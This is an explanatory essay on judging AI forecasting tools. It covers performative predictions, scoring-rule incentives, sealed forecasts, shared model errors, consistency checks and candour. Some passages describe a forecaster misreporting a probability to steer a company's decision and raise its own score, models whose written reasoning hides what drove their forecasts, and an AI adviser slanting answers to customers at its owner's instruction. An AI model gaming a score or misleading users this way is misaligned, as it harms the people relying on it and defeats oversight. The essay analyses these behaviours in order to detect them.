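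Forecasting 10% from the start wouldn't have helped the tool's score. The hospitals would have done nothing, hackers would have succeeded at about 80 of them, and the score would have been 0.65. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a similar problem with Covid-19. In its simplified example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. A small outbreak follows every forecast above 50%, and a large one follows every other forecast, so no probability is correct.

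If people respond gradually to a forecast, at least one forecast matches the risk it produces, but it may look useless. Suppose the risk is 80% when the forecast is 0%, and falls by six percentage points for every ten points added to the forecast. A forecast of 50% then produces a risk of 50%. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as for someone who answers 50% out of ignorance.

### Why the accurate forecast may not score best

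The term "performative prediction" comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). One of its examples is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. That paper studied prediction models rather than single probabilities. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to forecasts. If a forecaster publishes the probability p, the event has the probability f(p). A forecast is self-consistent when f(p) = p, meaning the event is exactly as likely as the forecaster said.

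Take the case f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p. The self-consistent forecast solves p = 0.1 + 0.6p, so it is 0.1/0.4 = 25%. It doesn't get the best score:

| Published forecast | Chance of the event afterwards | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.138 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The expected Brier score is still f(1 − f) + (f − p)², but f is now the event's chance after publication. A forecaster with influence can therefore reduce the first term too, by making the event more predictable. Publishing 0% raises the second term to 0.01 but cuts the first from 0.1875 to 0.09. The log score rules out 0%, since the event might happen, but it still rewards understating the chance. The best report is about 5%, and the event then happens about 13% of the time.

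A self-defeating forecast can reverse the incentive. If f(p) = 0.3 − 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is again 25%, but the best Brier score comes from publishing 29%, after which the event happens 24% of the time. A forecaster whose warnings reduce a fairly unlikely risk therefore scores slightly better by overstating it.

Self-consistency isn't always enough either. In a bank-run example by Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although a run is nine times as likely after the 90% forecast. A tool that always published 90% in such cases would look perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a prediction with this kind of stability as one whose optimality can't be refuted by the data it induces. The best expected Brier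 score in the bank-run example, 0.054, comes from forecasting a run with certainty, which makes the probability of a run 94.6%.

These incentives can matter even if a developer doesn't want influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that economic competition can favour systems whose predictions shape outcomes. For example, if developers keep whichever live systems score best, they may keep some that scored well partly because people acted on their forecasts. Backtests can't favour systems this way because the outcomes are already fixed.

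### How large the error can get

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring report isn't self-consistent, even though exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent unless it is 0% or 100%.

They also prove limits on the error. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the limit is

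Gap between the best-scoring report and the event's actual chance ≤ influence × distance of the report from 50%

Influence here is the most that the event's probability can move per one-point change in the forecast. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves that probability by at most one point, influence is 0.1 and the gap is at most five points. The gap approaches zero as influence does. In the worked example, influence is 0.6, so the gap for a report of 0% can be at most 30 points, and it is actually ten.

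Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average error was about the same as putting seven percentage points too many on one outcome and seven too few on another. These were toy cases in which the forecast often had a strong effect on the outcome, so they don't show how large real tools' errors are.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as an evaluator likes, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to offering an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given level of influence. In their model, market prices settle close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little effect, but that doesn't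 help with a single tool that many people read.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster can correctly predict a large outbreak without social distancing and a small one with it. Publishing these forecasts affects which decision officials make, but not what happens after each decision.

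Forecasting the outcome separately under each of two possible decisions works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. The forecasts can also mislead if something else influences both the decision and the outcome, for instance if officials order distancing when cases are already rising. Officials choose only one option, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

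A forecaster can improve its score by misreporting a forecast that influences a decision. Hudson and Boeken and colleagues both illustrate this with an earlier example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two projects has the better forecast. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for A, the company chooses B, and the expected score improves to 0.1875. The false forecast halves the company's chance of success, but the record contains only the accurate forecast for B.

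One solution is for the company to choose at random, giving every project some chance, and to weight each score by the inverse of that chance. If the company selected a project that had a 1% chance, it would multiply the forecast's score by 100. The forecaster then has a reason to be honest about every project, but the company must sometimes choose a bad one on purpose. Hudson doubts that human decision-makers can commit to this.

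Hudson instead proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by its lead over the others. Making the event more predictable then helps all the forecasters equally, so none gains an advantage by it. The company would use the more favourable forecast for each project. A forecaster who reported 20% for A while a rival reported 50% would not change the decision and would trail the rival by 0.09. Hudson proves that this method leads to the best decision when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but has tested it only in a toy environment. If two AI tools share the same mistaken belief about project A, competition between them won't expose it.

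Comparing forecasters' scores on the same question also weakens the incentive when the forecasts don't depend on a decision. In the worked case, publishing 0% instead of 25% improves the forecaster's own Brier score by 0.0875, but gives it a lead of only 0.0125 over a rival who stays at 25%. A rival who anticipates the effect and forecasts 10% scores better than the forecaster.

### Sealed forecasts and questions that nobody can influence

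Evaluators can also score only forecasts that nobody has read. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes hiding a small, random share of an AI system's answers and having an automatic process score them. Users read the other answers, which don't count towards the score. The system then scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this effect by training a system to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits partly followed the published prediction. After training, the system's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 after the system published a prediction of 6. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate. The score on hidden predictions was correct, but it only measured accuracy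 when nobody saw the forecast.

Users of warnings often want to know what would happen if nobody acted on them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want answers that turn into "self-negating prophecies". In the hospital example, sealing some of the warnings would show that 80% was right when nobody acted, but it would also mean withholding those warnings from hospitals that were about to be attacked.

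Sealing also wastes data, because only the sealed forecasts can be scored. If confirming a small lead takes 600 scored questions and the evaluator seals one forecast in ten, the tool has to answer 6,000. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that nobody may ask a second system a sealed question, because the second system's answer could influence the event instead. This rule would be hard to enforce when anyone can consult several similar AI tools.

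A simpler fix is to score only questions where forecasts have little influence on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 project that used short horizons, so that new public health measures would have little time to change the numbers. A tool's forecast of tomorrow's temperature has no effect on the weather. But this approach excludes many of the warnings that people most need, and forecasts that had little influence when a tool had 100 users may have more when it has millions.

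### Evidence of influence

Forecasting companies say that clients, including some traders, act on their output. Hürriyet Daily News quotes a founder of Mantic, who thinks AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, and reports that the company has also worked for the British government. A founder of Preseen says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy. Neither founder gives a measurement of any effect. Trading on a share price forecast could directly change that price, but trading on an election forecast is much less likely to change who wins.

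People can also ignore a forecast. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI tools about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a goal the blog's author and his allies are working towards. The tools put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. If the campaigners had given up in response, the forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling, but the author writes that he hasn't lost hope.

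Experiments provide better evidence that AI answers can change what people believe. Xu and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts, even when the researchers had prompted it to be overconfident. The study didn't establish why. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that participants in a 1,364-person experiment became more confident after seeing a language model's answer, though the questions weren't about future events.

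If many people consult AI tools, shared errors matter more than individual ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably memorised. With errors this correlated, averaging the three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters.

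Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If the crowd had known the true probabilities and the models' own mistakes had been unrelated, the models' errors would still have correlated at about 0.5. The models also had no access to the news, so they lacked much of the same information. The observed correlation of 0.77 therefore suggests shared mistakes, but the models reason less alike than it implies.

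Newer models also make similar forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), by Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, all at Mantic, compared five models on 113 questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but removing it from the best combination of models hurt performance more than removing any other model. The sample is small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

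Spiro also tested whether AI forecasts had influenced the Metaculus crowd's. He used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it also moved towards the true outcomes, as expected when more news is available. After Spiro controlled for the movement towards the true outcomes, the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the distance towards the models' forecasts, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

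The 95% interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the data are consistent with the crowd shifting up to about four points towards the models when the two were 50 percentage points apart. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It is an even weaker test of AI influence today, because none of the three models existed in early 2023 and few forecasters had used ChatGPT for long.

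Spiro's last test compared the topics on which people and models tended to overestimate probabilities. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards, whereas one would expect the correlation to rise if people were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. But each correlation is based on five topics, and the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.92).

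None of these studies measured whether an AI forecast changed an event. They show that AI answers can change people's beliefs and that several models share errors, and the companies' accounts suggest that some clients act on forecasts. People who argue that AI tools could cause a bank run or prevent a disaster are inferring the effect on events from these separate findings.

To measure how much publishing forecasts changes outcomes, a developer could publish forecasts for a random half of a set of questions and keep the rest sealed. If about a quarter of the events would happen without a published forecast, the test would need about 1,200 independent questions in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in that rate. The developer would have to analyse self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts separately, since their effects could cancel out in the average.

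## From forecasting scores to trust in other reasoning

A typical tournament question, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, is how many vehicles Tesla will deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Someone who uses an AI tool at work is more likely to ask why deliveries fell, whether a subsidy would revive them, or what the research says about electric cars and pollution. No official source will publish answers to these questions. A user who trusts the tool on them because of its forecasting record assumes that whatever earned the score also produces good explanations, comparisons and summaries.

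### Why forecasting skill might carry over

Forecasters have to find relevant facts, work out how often similar events happen, judge what causes what, and avoid overreacting to the latest news. These skills also help answer other questions. *Martingale Score* (2025), which tests how language models revise their beliefs, treats accurate forecasting as a strong proxy for rational reasoning under uncertainty.

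Telling the Future (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, gives examples of how the company's system researched questions for the Metaculus Cup. The system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. A tool that can do this can probably also find evidence for a summary.

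There is some evidence that people's forecasting skill transfers. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, report that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate and that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a short test from FRI that predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance in other settings. But those settings also involve forecasting, and the link with intelligence may not hold for software. A developer can raise a tool's score by improving its news search or recalibrating its forecasts, and neither improves its explanations.

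### Good forecasts with poor reasons

Forecasting seems to exercise causal judgment, at least in people. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* found causal reasoning in 77% of forecasters' written rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%. However, half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer, and a Brier score depends only on the forecast probability and the outcome.

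*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) graded AI systems' reasons separately from their answers. It gave six models questions that had already resolved and let them search only articles published before a chosen date. In some settings, the models also had to draw a graph of the events that would lead to the outcome. A language model then built a reference graph with hindsight, and the paper counted how many of that graph's five most important events each model had named.

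| Setting | Correct answers | Key events named when the answer was right | Key events named when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no graph | 58.7% | – | – |
| Graph only | 56.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search only | 68.8% | – | – |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 10.8% | 8.0% |

Search improved accuracy by ten percentage points, but requiring models to work out causes didn't improve it. Models that answered correctly gave only slightly better causal accounts than those that answered wrongly. Their sources differed more. With search and a graph, 62.6% of the sources cited for right answers were in the reference set, compared with 48.0% for wrong answers.

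The reference graphs are a poor standard for grading, though. When a graph had too few events, the program added more causes until it had enough. Human annotators accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. These errors could hide a real link between causal understanding and accuracy, so the experiment is stronger evidence that search drives scores than it is that causal understanding has no effect on them.

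A second difficulty is that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models trained for forecasting. When the researchers removed an influential source from the prompt, the forecast often changed but the written reasoning didn't. The models had also largely settled on an answer before writing any reasoning. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports that the models trained for long step-by-step reasoning wrote the cleanest explanations but were the worst at ignoring what they knew about the outcomes.

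Grading the explanations can't fully solve this. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues had a language model grade forecasters' reasoning on five criteria, including the choice of sources and whether the probability followed from the argument. On 170 predictions, its grades differed from human raters' grades by less than 0.5 on average, out of a maximum of 4. But the model and the human raters saw only the written reasoning, and a well-argued explanation can get a high grade even if it didn't influence the forecast.

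Anyone who wants to rely on a tool's explanations therefore needs two further tests. The first is to check the tool's factual claims against the sources it cites, which matters even more for summaries. The second is to remove the evidence presented as decisive in the explanation and see whether the forecast changes.

### Longer horizons

FRI compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the questions had resolved, and FRI used these to measure accuracy.

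FRI found that the more accurate forecasters didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates than the others, so their records can't settle the dispute. Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, since nobody knows yet which estimates for 2100 are right. The test was also fairly weak, because individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Their scores may therefore have reflected too little skill to correlate with anything. The next questions resolve in 2030.

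The resolved questions show that a good forecasting record can fail to carry over to another subject. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that starting from the historical base rate, usually the winning method, may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws. But results in AI tend to rise together, so all four misses may come from the same mistake.

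The best long-range evidence comes from forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). The forecasters predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

| | Nuclear powers | Borders |
|---|---|---|
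| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists forecast more accurately than others on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders. This fits the idea that an advantage on short-term questions reflects knowledge that lasts, but two subjects are too few to establish a rule. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers.

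Part of the rise in the Brier score occurs because more happens in 25 years than in five, not because skill fades. One of the 42 nuclear questions would have resolved Yes within five years, and five would have within 25. That difference alone raises the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition from 0.02 to 0.10.

No comparable record exists for AI tools, and old predictions are a poor substitute. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to judge. For now, developers can publish how much more accurate a tool's forecasts are than the base rate when made one week, three months and a year ahead. If the advantage nearly disappears at a year, users have little reason to trust the tool's answers about 2040.

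### Conditional and causal questions

To compare policies, a user needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a tariff passes and the chance if it doesn't. Companies already sell these. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the company's tool forecasts both cases together to keep them consistent with each other, but consistent forecasts can both be wrong.

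A 2026 Astral Codex Ten post reported that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The post gives no figures and names no models, and newer systems may have narrowed the gap. Experts the author spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. FRI is working on a new benchmark.

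Even a perfect conditional forecast can give the wrong advice if, as with distancing ordered when cases are already rising, the policy responds to the problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a city is entering a crime wave, and that the city is more likely to hire extra police if it is:

| | Chance that the city hires | Chance that crime rises if it hires | Chance that crime rises if it doesn't |
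|---|---|---|---|
| Crime wave | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| No crime wave | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Correct conditional forecast | | 52% | 38% |

Hiring police lowers the chance of rising crime by ten percentage points, whether or not there is a crime wave. But cities mostly hire during crime waves, so the correct conditional forecasts of rising crime are 52% with hiring and 38% without. A mayor who mistook this 14-point difference for the effect of hiring would wrongly conclude that hiring police makes crime more likely to rise.

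The experts told Astral Codex Ten that a tool could get around this by forecasting every combination of the relevant circumstances. In the example, separate forecasts for the two situations reveal the true effect. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI system. The method still fails if the tool leaves out the circumstance that matters. At least one company is trying something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

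Such studies are difficult because nobody can score the forecast for the option that wasn't chosen. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids the problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. An evaluator can run the same game twice with one change and score a causal forecast against the difference. This can show whether a tool distinguishes conditional from causal questions, but not whether it can correctly predict what tariffs do in a real economy.

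*No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses real policies instead. It asked language models and 12 people how five policy events would affect activity in Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on a Chinese social network. The answer key was the difference between actual activity and a statistical model's estimate of what it would have been without each policy. If something else changed activity in the same weeks, the answer key would include that effect as if the policy had caused it. The 40 questions also cover only five events, and a forecaster who always answered "increase" would be right 40% of the time.

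Randomised trials would provide better answers to score the tool's forecasts against. If a government assigns a job-training programme to some towns at random, a developer can record the tool's forecast of the effect before the results are published. Accurate forecasts across many such trials would justify some trust in the tool on policy, at least for the kinds of policy that governments test this way.

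### The questions decision-makers bring

Good Judgment objects that benchmark questions differ from its clients' questions, which involve novel geopolitical situations, emerging risks and sparse data. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment adds that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, while most client work requires probabilities across several outcomes or a range of values, with reasons. Clients also need help deciding what to ask, which no benchmark measures. Good Judgment sells all these services, so it gains if clients believe AI tools can't provide them.

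The complaint about yes-or-no questions doesn't apply to FutureEval, where bots did relatively well on questions that asked for a number. The point about reasons is more convincing because Telling the Future, whose author has the opposite interest, also argues that decision-makers can't do much with a single probability. They need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change the odds. The author thinks AI tools could meet this need because they can answer many follow-up questions quickly and cheaply.

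Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites an FRI survey, published in February 2026, in which many respondents thought that AI does well on weather, sports and finance but struggles with geopolitics, where data is scarce. These are opinions, but *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) provides some evidence that performance depends on the subject. It found that giving models news articles made their forecasts more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours and recent events, which would also distort a summary of the evidence.

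An organisation can run its own test by collecting the questions its managers ask over several months, before anyone checks whether they suit a forecasting contest. Both the tool and the organisation's usual advisers would answer them. Some answers can be checked against what happened. For the rest, reviewers who don't know who wrote each answer can judge whether it describes the evidence accurately and helps with the decision.

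### Checking consistency when no outcome will come

An evaluator can catch some errors without knowing any outcome, because probabilities must be consistent with each other. For example, the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten such rules into tests.

They measure each violation by the money it would cost the forecaster. Suppose a tool gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. At those odds, a contract that pays $1 if a given party wins is worth 60 cents. Buying one on each party would cost $1.20 and return $1 whoever won.

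To put violations of different rules on one scale, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who corrects the tool's probabilities. On each question, the trader earns ln(new probability ÷ old probability) dollars, using the probabilities of the answer that turns out to be true. If the trader moves both parties to 50%, the question about the winner loses 18 cents, because ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18. The question about the loser earns 22 cents, because the probability of defeat rose from 40% to 50%. The trader is sure to make 4 cents. If a tool gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the largest sure profit is

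Sure profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and allow a sure profit of one cent, the threshold for failing the test. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points off, but they allow a sure profit of nearly 6 cents because the log scale penalises errors near 0% or 100% more heavily.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, on questions from forecasting sites and questions generated from news. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with worse Brier scores and how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed each test on the forecasting-site questions.

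| Test | Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
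| All ten tests | | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

Consistency on conditional questions predicted accuracy best, while on the news questions, models that did better on the negation test tended to forecast less accurately. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models are better at both. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten consistency tests combined. With so few models, all these correlations are imprecise. Newer systems may also fail the tests less often. Telling the Future says that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, though they still sometimes misapply probability.

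A tool can be consistent and still be wrong. If it gives a high probability that a useless drug works, it can also give coherent probabilities for everything that would follow. Paleka and colleagues mention three tests that a forecaster who always says 50% would pass, including negation and paraphrase, but by their definitions that forecaster passes seven of the ten. They also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but not reliably more accurate. If a developer trained a tool to pass the tests, its passes could therefore stop being evidence of accuracy.

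Failures are more informative, because if two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. This makes the tests useful on distant questions, and Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of them about events up to 2028. A user can also run one by hand. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a constant yearly risk f over T years:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war compounds to 63% over a century. If a tool gives 1% for next year and 5% for the century, it should be able to explain why the risk would fall so sharply.

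Some questions, such as whether a tax is fair, will never resolve. *Martingale Score* extends testing to these, using debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Reasoners shouldn't be able to predict which way new evidence will move their opinions, because if they could, they should have moved already. A model that regularly becomes surer of its first opinion as it reasons is therefore entrenching that opinion. The test can detect this without anyone deciding which side is right, but a model that passes can still reach a bad conclusion.

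### Accuracy and candour

All the evidence so far concerns what a tool can work out, but users also need it to tell them what it has worked out. Suppose a bank enters its AI adviser in a forecasting tournament, and the adviser gives honest probabilities and earns an excellent score. A customer then asks about one of the bank's own funds. The adviser estimates a 30% chance of a loss within a year, but the bank has instructed it to reassure customers, so it replies that "some risk is always present". The tournament score is genuine, but it is not evidence that this reply is honest, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only in answers that will be scored, and nobody scores what the adviser says to customers.

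Forethought proposes "flip tests" for this kind of bias. An evaluator asks the same question twice, changing only whether the company involved is the tool's owner or a competitor. A variant changes the user's stated opinion to see whether the tool flatters people. Forethought would also penalise tools for hedging that hides a commitment, as in the bank's reply.

Flip tests don't require outcomes and take relatively few questions. If the two answers in a pair typically differ by ten percentage points for unrelated reasons, about 90 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average slant of three points. But the two versions have to be equivalent in every other respect, since there may be good reasons to rate one company's product as riskier.

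Evaluators should run these tests through ordinary customer accounts, because an owner could give known examiners a more candid version. They can also ask tournament questions through the same accounts and compare the answers with those the tool submitted for scoring. Large differences would show that customers aren't getting the forecasts that earned the record. But this comparison could miss some slanting, because an owner might slant only the answers that affect its profits.

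Looking inside the model could help with those answers. Sarfati and colleagues trained simple programs to read a model's internal activity while the researchers removed evidence or inserted distractions. The programs predicted which way the forecast moved in 84% of cases, including some where the written reasoning concealed the influence. The experiment didn't test a model whose owner had told it to mislead customers. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which an outside evaluator can usually get only with the developer's permission.
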